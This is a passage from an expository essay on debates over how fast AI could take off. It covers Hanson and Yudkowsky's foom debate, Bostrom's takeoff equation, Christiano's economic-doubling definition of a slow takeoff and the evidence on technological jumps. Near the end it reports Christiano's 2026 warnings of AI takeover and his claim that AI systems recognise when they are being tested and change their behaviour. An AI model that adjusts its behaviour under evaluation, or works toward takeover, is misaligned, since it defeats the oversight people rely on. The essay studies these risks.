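Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject again in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013); "foom" was their nickname for AI that improves itself very quickly. By Hanson's account, they agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that long historical trends were suggestive but not strong evidence. They disagreed most about the chance that a single program would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

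Hanson, too, expected a dramatic acceleration. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum earlier that year, he still forecast a new growth mode, now with a doubling time of a week to a month. But he expected the whole economy to accelerate. He argued that most improvements are small and come from people who build and use things, and that a system with many interacting parts improves smoothly because no single part matters much. He noted that world output from 1950 to 2003 showed no short-term acceleration traceable to any particular technology. He thought even the transition to machine workers would more likely come from copying human brains in software than from a powerful new theory of intelligence.

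Hanson also used the outcomes of earlier transitions to argue against a takeover by one group. The kind of life now on Earth apparently eliminated every trace of its rivals, and humans displaced other apes. Farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking between competitors. A group that invents a better plough can't easily stop its neighbours from copying it. Shared technical standards make copying easier, and a firm that buys its inputs from others passes on some of its gains to them.

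Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that keeps a set of tools secret and uses them to improve one another until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, decades before most people used them, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which normally accumulate across a large community. He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds would be an exception.

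Yudkowsky thought the difference lay in how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Engelbart's software left his programmers' brains as they were, whereas an AI that rewrote its own program would be changing the thing that does the inventing. Yudkowsky therefore did not accept that a handful of past transitions could settle the matter. Comparison with earlier cases works well when a task closely resembles them, but he expected it to fail when the underlying causes change. Moore's law, for example, recorded what human engineers achieved at human speed. If minds running a million times faster did the engineering, progress ought to be faster than the old trend.

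He offered the origin of life as a precedent. For about nine billion years after the Big Bang, stars formed and burned out without passing anything on to later stars. Then a molecule began to copy itself with errors, and improvements could accumulate. No extrapolation from the earlier record would have predicted what followed.

The argument is persuasive against treating old doubling times as a law, and Hanson himself gave a 25–50% chance that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. It gives less support to the claim about a single project, because redesigned minds could speed up everyone's research at once. Yudkowsky also admitted that his reasoning supported only loose, qualitative conclusions. He had never thought of testing his theory against past growth rates until Hanson suggested it.

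The value of a head start depends on how fast the economy grows as well as how far knowledge spreads. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, a group three months ahead of its rivals on the same growth curve is about 1% larger. If the economy doubles every month, as Hanson thought possible, the same lead makes the group eight times as large as its rivals. Secrecy would therefore be far more valuable under Hanson's growth forecast than it has been, and his expectation of a broadly shared takeoff depends on ideas continuing to leak, at a rate that roughly keeps up with the faster growth.

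### Returns on reinvested cognition

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to turn the dispute into a question that economists could study: if an AI uses its intelligence to improve its own hardware or software, how much intelligence does it gain, and how soon can it reinvest that gain? He borrowed the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a reactor. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

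The speed of growth depends as much on the time between rounds as on k. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same k and no delayed neutrons, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second.

For AI, a k below 1 would mean that improvements run out. For example, if the gain from research is the natural logarithm of the effort, an AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gains 6.908, and reinvesting that gain raises the figure only to 6.915. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, a view Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson. If k is well above 1 and the rounds of improvement are short, one machine could go through many of them before anybody built a new chip factory.

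Yudkowsky expected a high k mainly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so natural selection does not seem to have met steeply diminishing returns. He called this short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Selection for intelligence probably strengthened over the period, and if so, the later step took more selection than its length suggests. The comparison also measures how hard it was for evolution to improve brains, which may differ from how hard it would be for an engineer or an AI.

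Computer chess gives a more direct measurement, but it offers evidence for both sides. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, while using a fifth of the computing power, so better software can greatly improve performance. With the same software, however, each equal gain in rating requires multiplying the computing power. People also wrote the better software, so the comparison doesn't show how much a chess program, or any other AI, could have gained by improving itself.

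Yudkowsky leaned towards scepticism that growth would run away if human brains stayed unimproved. In that case, he found it plausible that technology would change the world about as much between 2000 and 2100 as it had in the previous century. He did not rely on the historical hyperbolic trend, and his view differs from Kremer's model, in which growth accelerates because there are more people. Yudkowsky expected adding minds to matter less than making them faster or larger, and improving their design to matter most. He complained that Hanson's model of copied human workers left these improvements out. Hanson answered that every formal model omits important factors, and that omitting them did not mean he thought them negligible.

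The paper uses two comparisons to consider whether one AI project could pull ahead of the others. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees never caught up with early humans in this way, since genes for better brains did not cross between the species. AI projects that fell behind could catch up as China did if they could trade code and discoveries, but would be left behind like the chimpanzees if designs were incompatible or secret. Yudkowsky leaned towards a local takeoff, mostly because he expected returns high enough to turn a lead of days into one that rivals could not close. He also gave some weight to Hanson's point that successful methods might become standard across projects, which would make trade easier.

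### Bostrom's takeoff equation

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom opened his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with Hanson's growth modes and the prospect of an economy that doubles every two weeks. When he came to model the takeoff itself, he left the economy out and wrote an equation for the intelligence of a single system:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from the system's developers and the outside world. Beyond a point that Bostrom called the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself.

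Suppose that, after the crossover, optimisation power is proportional to intelligence I, and that intelligence is initially growing at 50% a year. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential and I is 2.7 times its starting value after two years. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, growth is linear and I only doubles in that time. But if recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to I, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve, the equation becomes

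dI/dt = s·I²

where s is a constant. This is the hyperbola with B = 1 again, and it reaches infinity after exactly two years.

Evidence about recalcitrance is therefore crucial, but the history of computing does not settle whether recalcitrance falls. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that production of computer hardware rose exponentially while costs fell. Rapid progress may reflect growing effort more than easier problems, although some of the fall in costs came from advances outside the industry. Intelligence also has no agreed unit, a problem Ord raises for all such models. Economists can estimate whether world output has doubled, but "twice as intelligent" has no standard meaning, so nobody can measure B for intelligence as Kremer did for population.

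Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. These categories don't depend on economic output. A faster takeoff makes it more likely that the leading project completes its takeoff before its nearest rival has begun, and Bostrom thought such a project might gain enough power to dominate the world.

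## Slow takeoff defined by how fast the economy doubles

Bostrom measured takeoff as the time from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, but no published statistic shows when AI reaches either level. In February 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based only on world output. In "Takeoff speeds", a post on his blog The Sideways View, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

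Doubling in four years takes average growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Christiano described a fast takeoff as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. In effect, he asked whether growth would stay at intermediate rates long enough for output to double.

### Where the definition came from

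Christiano thought an intelligence explosion was very likely. He described his own hypothesis as "continuously accelerating hyperbolic growth" and referred readers to his 2017 post "Hyperbolic growth" for the numbers. He applied the single curve of von Foerster and Kremer to the arrival of machine intelligence.

*Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, fits such a curve to De Long's output series, leaving out his adjustment for new goods. In this fit, doubling the world economy multiplies the amount it adds each year by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, compared with exactly 2 under exponential growth. The scale exponent B is therefore between 0.5 and 0.75, somewhat below Kremer's estimates for population. With B at 0.5, an economy currently growing 1% a year would reach its singularity in 200 years.

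The predicted date of the singularity varies widely with the period used to fit the trend. Growth from the year 1 to 500 implies a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implies about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies the late twentieth century. AI Impacts concluded that history is consistent with extreme increases in growth, but noted that the world had fallen far behind the trend over the previous half-century. The group also couldn't tell whether the size of the economy or of the population had driven the acceleration. If population had driven it, growth would be expected to slow unless machines could replace workers.

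The page is unsigned. Its data end in 2013, but a footnote cites a March 2019 version of Wikipedia, so the current text is later than both of Christiano's posts, though the calculations may be older.

Christiano argued that, counterintuitively, a slower takeoff under his definition means larger effects sooner. If AI well short of superintelligence can already double world output in four years, whoever builds superintelligence will do so in a world that AI has already transformed. In a fast takeoff, the world looks much as it did in 2018 until one group is about to gain a decisive advantage. He expected a slow takeoff mainly because a slightly worse AI should be easier to build and almost as useful. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

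Yudkowsky objected to the word "sooner". In a slow takeoff, the large effects come sooner relative to the date of superintelligence, but that date isn't fixed and may depend on how AI develops. A slow takeoff could therefore bring its large effects later, counting from today, than a fast one. Christiano's claim is safest as a statement that the economy changes before superintelligence arrives.

### What "before" has to mean

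If "before" only required the four-year interval to end first, the definition would exclude almost nothing, because any economy that grew steadily up to an explosion would pass, however violent the explosion. If the first one-year doubling runs from time T to T + 1, and output grew at all between T − 3 and T, then output more than doubled in the four years from T − 3 to T + 1. A four-year doubling must therefore have ended slightly before T + 1.

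The four-year interval must therefore end before the one-year interval begins. AI Impacts read the definition this way when it searched for historical precedents.

A hyperbola is the natural first case, since Christiano expected one. If τ is the number of years left until the singularity, output is proportional to τ^(−1/B), so it doubles each time τ shrinks by a factor of 2^B. It follows that

the four-year doubling ends when τ = 4/(2^B − 1)

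the one-year doubling begins when τ = 2^B/(2^B − 1)

The first value is larger, meaning earlier, whenever 2^B is less than 4, so a hyperbola passes if B is below 2. At the limit, where B is 2, each doubling takes a quarter as long as the one before, so a one-year doubling immediately follows a four-year doubling.

| B | Four-year doubling ends (years before singularity) | One-year doubling begins (years before singularity) | Takeoff |
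|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.7 | 3.4 | slow |
| 0.75 | 5.9 | 2.5 | slow |
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | slow |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | borderline |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | fast |

Kremer's estimates of B for population and AI Impacts' estimates for output are all well below 2, so anyone who expects AI to return the world to its old hyperbolic curve should expect a slow takeoff. The table also shows that even a slow takeoff can be very fast. With B at 1, the formula reaches infinity four years after the four-year doubling ends.

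### Growth modes as a fast takeoff

Hanson's model gives a different answer. Suppose an economy that doubles every 15 years gains a new mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks, the slowest of the three speeds in Hanson's two-week forecast. If total output is the sum of the two modes, the new mode is too small to matter at the start of the four-year or one-year interval. The old mode grows by 20% in four years, so total output has doubled over four years once the new mode is 66% as large as the old one. The old mode grows by only 4.7% in one year, so total output has doubled over one year once the new mode is 91% as large as the old one.

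The new mode grows from 66% to 91% in a little less than half a doubling, or about a week. So the four-year doubling finishes 51 weeks after the one-year doubling began and one week before it ends, which fails the test by a wide margin. A year before the two modes are equal in size, the new one is producing at a rate of about $11 million a year in an economy of $74 trillion.

A plain sum makes the transition more abrupt than the CES formula Hanson preferred. In that formula, a power of 0.094 made the arrival of industry gradual. If the same power is used for the next mode, the new mode's weight takes three years to rise from 10% to 90%, instead of about 15 weeks. This still fails the test for slow takeoff, because the four-year doubling finishes about eight months after the one-year doubling begins. The new mode is so fast that a weight of 5% is enough to push growth above 100% a year. If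 the old economy doubles every 6.3 years, as in Hanson's fit, the test fails by only three months. If it doubles every 15 years, passing would take a power of about 0.05, which makes the changeover nearly twice as long.

Hanson's year-by-year example from 2004 also comes close to passing. If growth in 2041 is 6%, the same as in 2040, then growth of 8%, 14% and 50% in the next three years brings output to 1.96 times its level at the start of 2041. In 2045 output grows to two and a half times its size. If growth in 2041 had been 8.3%, the path would have passed in calendar-year statistics, and Hanson would have put that difference down to ordinary fluctuation. With growth constant within each year, the one-year doubling begins in late July 2044, before the four-year doubling ends in early January 2045.

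Hanson therefore forecast a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, although he put the chance of a sudden takeoff by a single program below 1%. This complicates the account in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which describes the "gradualist torch" as passing from Hanson to Christiano. Christiano inherited the view that many people and firms would share in the change, but his growth curve came from the tradition that Hanson had set out to replace.

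*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, models an economy without sudden jumps as the sum of output driven by AI and output driven by everything else. The AI part can grow smoothly for years and still be too small to affect the total until just before it dominates. Whether this counts as a slow takeoff depends on how quickly AI output doubles. If everything else doubles every 15 years, AI output must take longer than about seven months to double for the takeoff to count as slow.

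| Growth path | Four-year doubling ends | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| From 15 years to 2.3 weeks, plain sum | 51 weeks after the one-year doubling begins | fast |
| From 15 years to 2.3 weeks, as gradual as industry | 8 months after | fast |
| From 6.3 years to 2.3 weeks, as gradual as industry | 3 months after | fast |
| Hanson's 2004 example | 5½ months after | fast |
| AI output doubling every 6 months | 3 months after | fast |
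| AI output doubling every 8 months | 6 months before | slow |

Some futures don't fit the definition well. In the main example of Hanson's machine-intelligence model, output doubles every 18 months indefinitely. It soon completes a four-year doubling, and the takeoff counts as slow only because no one-year doubling ever follows. Yudkowsky's expectation is harder to classify, because he thought growth might stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. World output as statisticians measure it would then never double in a year. He was willing to argue for a fast takeoff on Christiano's terms if output included whatever the AI went on to build, for instance by consuming the solar system.

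### Precedents for a fast doubling

The four-to-one ratio can be applied at any speed, so it can also be used to test past accelerations. In AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues looked for times when world output doubled in n years without first doubling in 4n years. They used estimates from Wikipedia, mostly drawn from De Long.

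They found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 to 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It had also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no sign of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The second case depends on very sparse records. In the roughly 15,000 years just before 10,000 BC, output grew by $0.6 billion, and a doubling needed $1.8 billion. At that pace, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years, or longer if growth had been slower further back.

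The Middle Ages are a borderline case. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. However, it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, before a decline, so an earlier doubling had already been fast enough. AI Impacts treated the growth after 1300 as a recovery from a setback and left it out.

Both cases belong to the spread of farming, the same transition that was abrupt in Hanson's fit. The industrial revolution is not on the list, so by this measure it was a slow takeoff. A fast takeoff would therefore have a precedent, but probably only one, and the evidence for it is weak. De Long inferred output at these dates from population, and estimates of the population in 4000 BC differ twelvefold. A different population estimate for that date could remove either case. The data points are a thousand years or more apart, so the search could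 also have missed brief accelerations.

### Slow, continuous and late

Christiano's definition depends on how long the economy spends growing at intermediate speeds. It differs from another meaning people often give "slow takeoff", which is that AI improves continuously, without sudden jumps. AI output that doubles every six months on a perfectly smooth trend produces a fast takeoff. If ordinary AI products doubled the economy in four years and a secret project then achieved superintelligence overnight, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition, despite the jump.

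Continuous progress can also be very quick. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is very steep. Tom Davidson, the researcher whose model the essay discusses, considered "slow takeoff" a misnomer for this reason. He predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to all of it, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

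A third confusion is between the length of a takeoff and its date. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the LessWrong writer Raemon recalls having long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time. Raemon suggests this confusion arose partly because Christiano happened to expect both a smooth takeoff and a fairly distant one. But a smooth takeoff could well bring advanced AI earlier, because people would use AI to improve AI throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff they would hardly do so until near the end. Raemon worried that policymakers new to the subject would hear "slow" and conclude that they had plenty of time.

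*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for combining an early start with a gradual takeoff. AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Part of the argument is that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. The paper also argues that a year during the takeoff is worth more than a year before it, so giving up some time before the takeoff to gain more during it would be a good trade.

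The first of these steps is more plausible for continuity than for Christiano's definition of slow takeoff. If AGI arrives soon, weaker systems have little time to spread through the economy, which makes his definition harder to meet. If world output grows 3% a year for two years, it has to grow 37% a year for the next two to double in four years. If superintelligence arrives before that doubling is complete and doubles output within a year, the takeoff is fast by his definition, even if AI improved smoothly throughout.

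Raemon proposed replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or with "soft" and "hard", which have a longer history. "Continuous" and "discontinuous" would be accurate, but Raemon doubted that people would keep using such long words. All these pairs describe the shape of progress, so none exactly replaces a definition based on doubling times. One commenter on Raemon's post accepted "fast" as meaning the slope of the curve, but still wanted names that described a prediction. The commenter suggested "slow doubling before faster doubling", which is clumsy but matches Christiano's definition.

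## The argument that AI progress will be gradual

Christiano's definition by doublings makes a slow takeoff recognisable, but it gives no reason to expect one. His reasons take up most of the 2018 post and amount to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier.
2. The slightly worse AI will have almost as much effect on economic growth and military power.
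3. The effects will therefore arrive in steps, and AI will already have transformed the world by the time the most powerful systems appear.

The argument depends on competition among many well-funded developers, which Christiano expected. He argued that if a project could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could have spent half as much six months earlier on a less capable AI that would still transform the world, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. Competition for such profits should prevent large jumps in ability.

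In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered the post passage by passage in an online chat, then debated it live with Christiano. The transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021) contains most of the objections in their most forceful form.

### Objections and replies

Christiano thought the best argument against gradual AI progress came from human evolution. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but less than 10% of humans' impact. If AI follows the same pattern, an AI slightly worse than a powerful one will be nearly useless.

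Christiano replied that evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that the ability to do science was a side effect. He argued that a quantity nobody is trying to increase can jump when something related improves, whereas AI developers work on usefulness directly. Yudkowsky answered that, whatever evolution selected for, a modest number of genetic changes produced an animal that could learn metallurgy and nuclear physics, so there must be designs in which a small change brings ability in many fields at once. He is right that such designs exist, but Christiano's claim is that AI developers will find profitable intermediate designs first. The chimpanzee comparison can't settle this because evolution wasn't selecting for profitable designs.

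Yudkowsky also argued that a missing key insight could make the slightly worse version worthless. His examples included the Wright brothers' aeroplane and two systems from the laboratory DeepMind: AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump to money, since a large laboratory had taken over a problem that individual programmers used to work on. He agreed that a single trick often transforms one project, but thought this much rarer at the leading edge of a field, where people have already used the easy tricks.

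Another possibility is a threshold of generality, beyond which an AI can learn whatever it needs. Christiano expected developers to cross it early, with AIs weaker than people, because generality is so valuable that they would accept slow, expensive systems to get it. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true" but doubted that it would delay more powerful AI by much, because the developer could then give the system a hundred times more computing power. A slow takeoff requires both that someone builds an AI general enough to double the world economy in four years and that nobody builds a far more powerful one during those years. Christiano's argument has a serious gap here, because his premises establish the order of events but not the time between them.

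The same gap appears in the dispute over self-improving AI. Christiano argued that before any AI is great at improving itself, some AI will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky returned to his comparison with nuclear reactors. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction with a multiplication factor (his k) of 0.999 has shrunk about 22,000-fold, while one with a factor of 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold. But the speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. If a round of AI research took three months, a factor of 1.001 would mean growth of 0.4% a year, and nobody would notice that the field had crossed a threshold.

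Christiano therefore estimated the speed of progress at the point where AI overtakes human researchers. He expected AI to be improving research about as fast as people do by then, so its contribution would take around a year to double, not seconds. He suggested that later doublings might take six months, then three. The doubling times halve as in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, but they start at one year instead of two, so the series reaches its limit after two years without a jump.

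Nuclear weapons are the exception that Christiano admitted. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Grace lists four possible reasons for the jump: a newly discovered physical process, a sudden investment of about $23 billion in 2018 prices, late recognition that such weapons were possible, and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass. Christiano said he would be fairly convinced of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were as strong as those for a jump in explosives. AI differs in at least one respect, in that people had discussed very powerful AI for decades before they could build it.

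### Jumps in other technologies

To find out how unusual nuclear weapons were, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for similar jumps elsewhere. It covers 38 trends in about 21 fields and measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. If a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new record of 800 would represent 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years.

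AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was regular enough to show that the new point clearly departed from it. Twenty of the trends contained a jump of more than ten years. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, c. 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
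| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
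| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, but AI Impacts had picked trends it thought likely to contain one, so it regards the figure as a loose upper bound. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those proved large and robust on closer study, the rate would be 8%. Even in AI Impacts' sample, large, robust jumps accounted for only 14% of the average trend's total progress.

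Several of the jumps were in qualities few people wanted. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but it carried a small payload, wore out its barrels and could hit nothing smaller than a city. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first telegraph cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. These cases support Christiano's reply about chimpanzees, that leaps are most likely in things nobody is seriously trying to improve.

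The aeroplane is a better precedent for Yudkowsky's view. Planes improved steadily from 1903 but could not compete with ocean liners until one had the range to cross the Atlantic. By then, planes were about four times as fast as the liners, so steady progress in range caused a sudden jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings. But Grace notes that people who followed such trends could have predicted the jump, at least in the similar case of missiles.

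Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve people expected. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend in the Royal Navy's largest ships, which was close to a hyperbola with a singularity in the late 1860s. The singularity never came, and nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

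AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in the error rate of AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the standard method for recognising images. This fits Christiano's view, but ten years is a coarse threshold for AI. It would miss a jump equal to eight years of earlier progress, which is about how long ago he wrote his post.

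### History and the nature of intelligence

The 2021 debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky was partly about how technologies usually develop. Both accepted that one team can leap ahead where others have invested little. Christiano expected companies to spend trillions of dollars on AI before it became overwhelmingly powerful, which would leave few neglected paths. Yudkowsky thought the money could go to the wrong places. He noted that the first nuclear reactor was a small part of all military research. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's term "secrets" for valuable facts that few people know, and suggested that the route to the decisive AI might remain a secret while a trillion dollars went into related work.

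Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether intermediate AI could change the economy at all. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay ordinary until the final stage of AI development, largely because of regulation. He argued that people can already design a vaccine in a day but then wait years for permission to sell it. Christiano replied by listing things that could be built, including factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment, and thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them.

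Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed more deeply about the nature of intelligence. Yudkowsky believed in a "core of generality", a relatively simple mechanism that humans have and chimpanzees lack. He thought the first AI to acquire it would keep improving as its owners added computing power. Christiano found such accounts of intelligence "bonkers". He argued that if an AI could improve itself explosively in a day, one built years earlier could have done it in a month, and the explosion would have started then.

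This was hard to turn into predictions. Christiano expected Codex, OpenAI's new program for writing computer code, to earn modest revenue that would double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it advanced sharply within two. Because his view allowed both outcomes, either one would be little evidence for it, and Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's claims that recent history had vindicated him.

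Yudkowsky also fairly objected that the 2018 post treats smooth progress as the default and then finds each argument for a fast takeoff inconclusive. Someone could instead start from a fast takeoff and find the arguments for a slow one inconclusive. The default therefore needs its own evidence. AI Impacts' study provides some by finding that large jumps are uncommon, but it can't show whether intelligence is one of the exceptions.

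### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually bet on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which secondary-school students attempt six hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of this happening in any contest from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. Terms posted on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* required a credible public announcement about an AI built before 15 July 2025. Google and OpenAI both announced gold-level results that month, and Yudkowsky won.

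Christiano had worked out beforehand how much this result should count as evidence. Yudkowsky had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had, so an observer who had trusted both equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, an outcome to which Christiano gave 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, the same observer should have trusted Christiano only 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky. Christiano thought even a factor of two might be too much, since neither of them had studied the question for long. Theorem proving had also attracted little investment and had almost no past trend to extrapolate, so it was a poor test of his claims about crowded, profitable fields.

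He wrote that if he lost, the gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on steadily scaling up models. It might also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

The bet was about how soon AI would reach gold, though, and progress toward it was fairly gradual. A DeepMind system had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier, and the gold-level models of 2025 still failed the hardest problem. People outside the laboratories saw a bigger leap, because the best public model scored a little over 30% on the 2025 problems while the unreleased ones scored above 80%.

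### Fast progress without a jump

Developments since the debate have fit the premise that worse versions come first. Coding assistants improved step by step, much as Christiano had predicted, and investors spent enormous sums on AI well before anyone had built superintelligence. In 2023 he tried to quantify this evidence. He assumed that, if takeoff is fast, yearly AI revenue beforehand is equally likely to peak in any of the six tenfold ranges between $10 million and $10 trillion. Revenue of $1 billion, his estimate for that year, rules out the lowest two ranges and favours a slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion, the factor would be 3.

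A critic replied that a fast takeoff implies nothing about the revenue of weaker systems, and that translation alone was a $60-billion industry, so $1 billion should not have surprised anyone. The size of the factor does depend on the assumed range, but the revenue still counts against the view that weaker AI would have little commercial value. Other defenders of a fast takeoff say they always expected the break to come when AI could do AI research, which would make smooth progress before then only weak evidence against their view.

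The premise that a slightly worse AI has almost as much effect is more doubtful. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI have come to expect human-level systems soon, but think these will take a long time to transform the physical world. In *Paul Christiano*, a November interview, Patel (2026) asked why revenue growth was slowing when the evaluation group METR had found that AI progress had doubled in speed. If effects lag that far behind abilities, AI could improve gradually and still reach superintelligence before the economy has changed much.

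By then Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and even a president who wanted to stop them would be powerless. Christiano put the chance at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible. In a later lecture, reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he warned that AI systems can recognise when people are testing them and adjust their behaviour.

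He told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He wanted laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft.

None of this contradicts his premises. In his own example, research speeds up repeatedly within two years, and a slightly worse AI comes before every better one. Each step may be small, but people would have only months, and later weeks, to notice and correct a problem.

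Christiano's forecast is harder to reconcile with his definition of a slow takeoff. If superintelligence arrived in November 2027 and quickly doubled world output, a four-year doubling could come first only if output grew about 83% in the year before, after three years of 3% growth. The takeoff could still count as slow if the need to build factories and power stations delayed the one-year doubling by several years. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked him what would follow if everything happened in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano answered that some of his important assumptions would have failed, and that he wouldn't trust his prediction much at that point.

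## Roodman's 2020 forecast from 12,000 years of world output

Christiano expected AI to return the world economy to its old hyperbolic curve. But estimates of when that curve reaches infinity differed by centuries, and nobody had put a sound margin of error on them. Roodman tried to do so in a study for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He finished it in June 2020 and posted the technical paper on arXiv in May 2026.

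Open Philanthropy funded causes ranging from criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare to pandemic preparedness and AI safety. How to divide money among them depends partly on how different the future could be from the present, so the organisation wanted to know whether the pattern of growth over thousands of years could help it predict the future.

### The outside view

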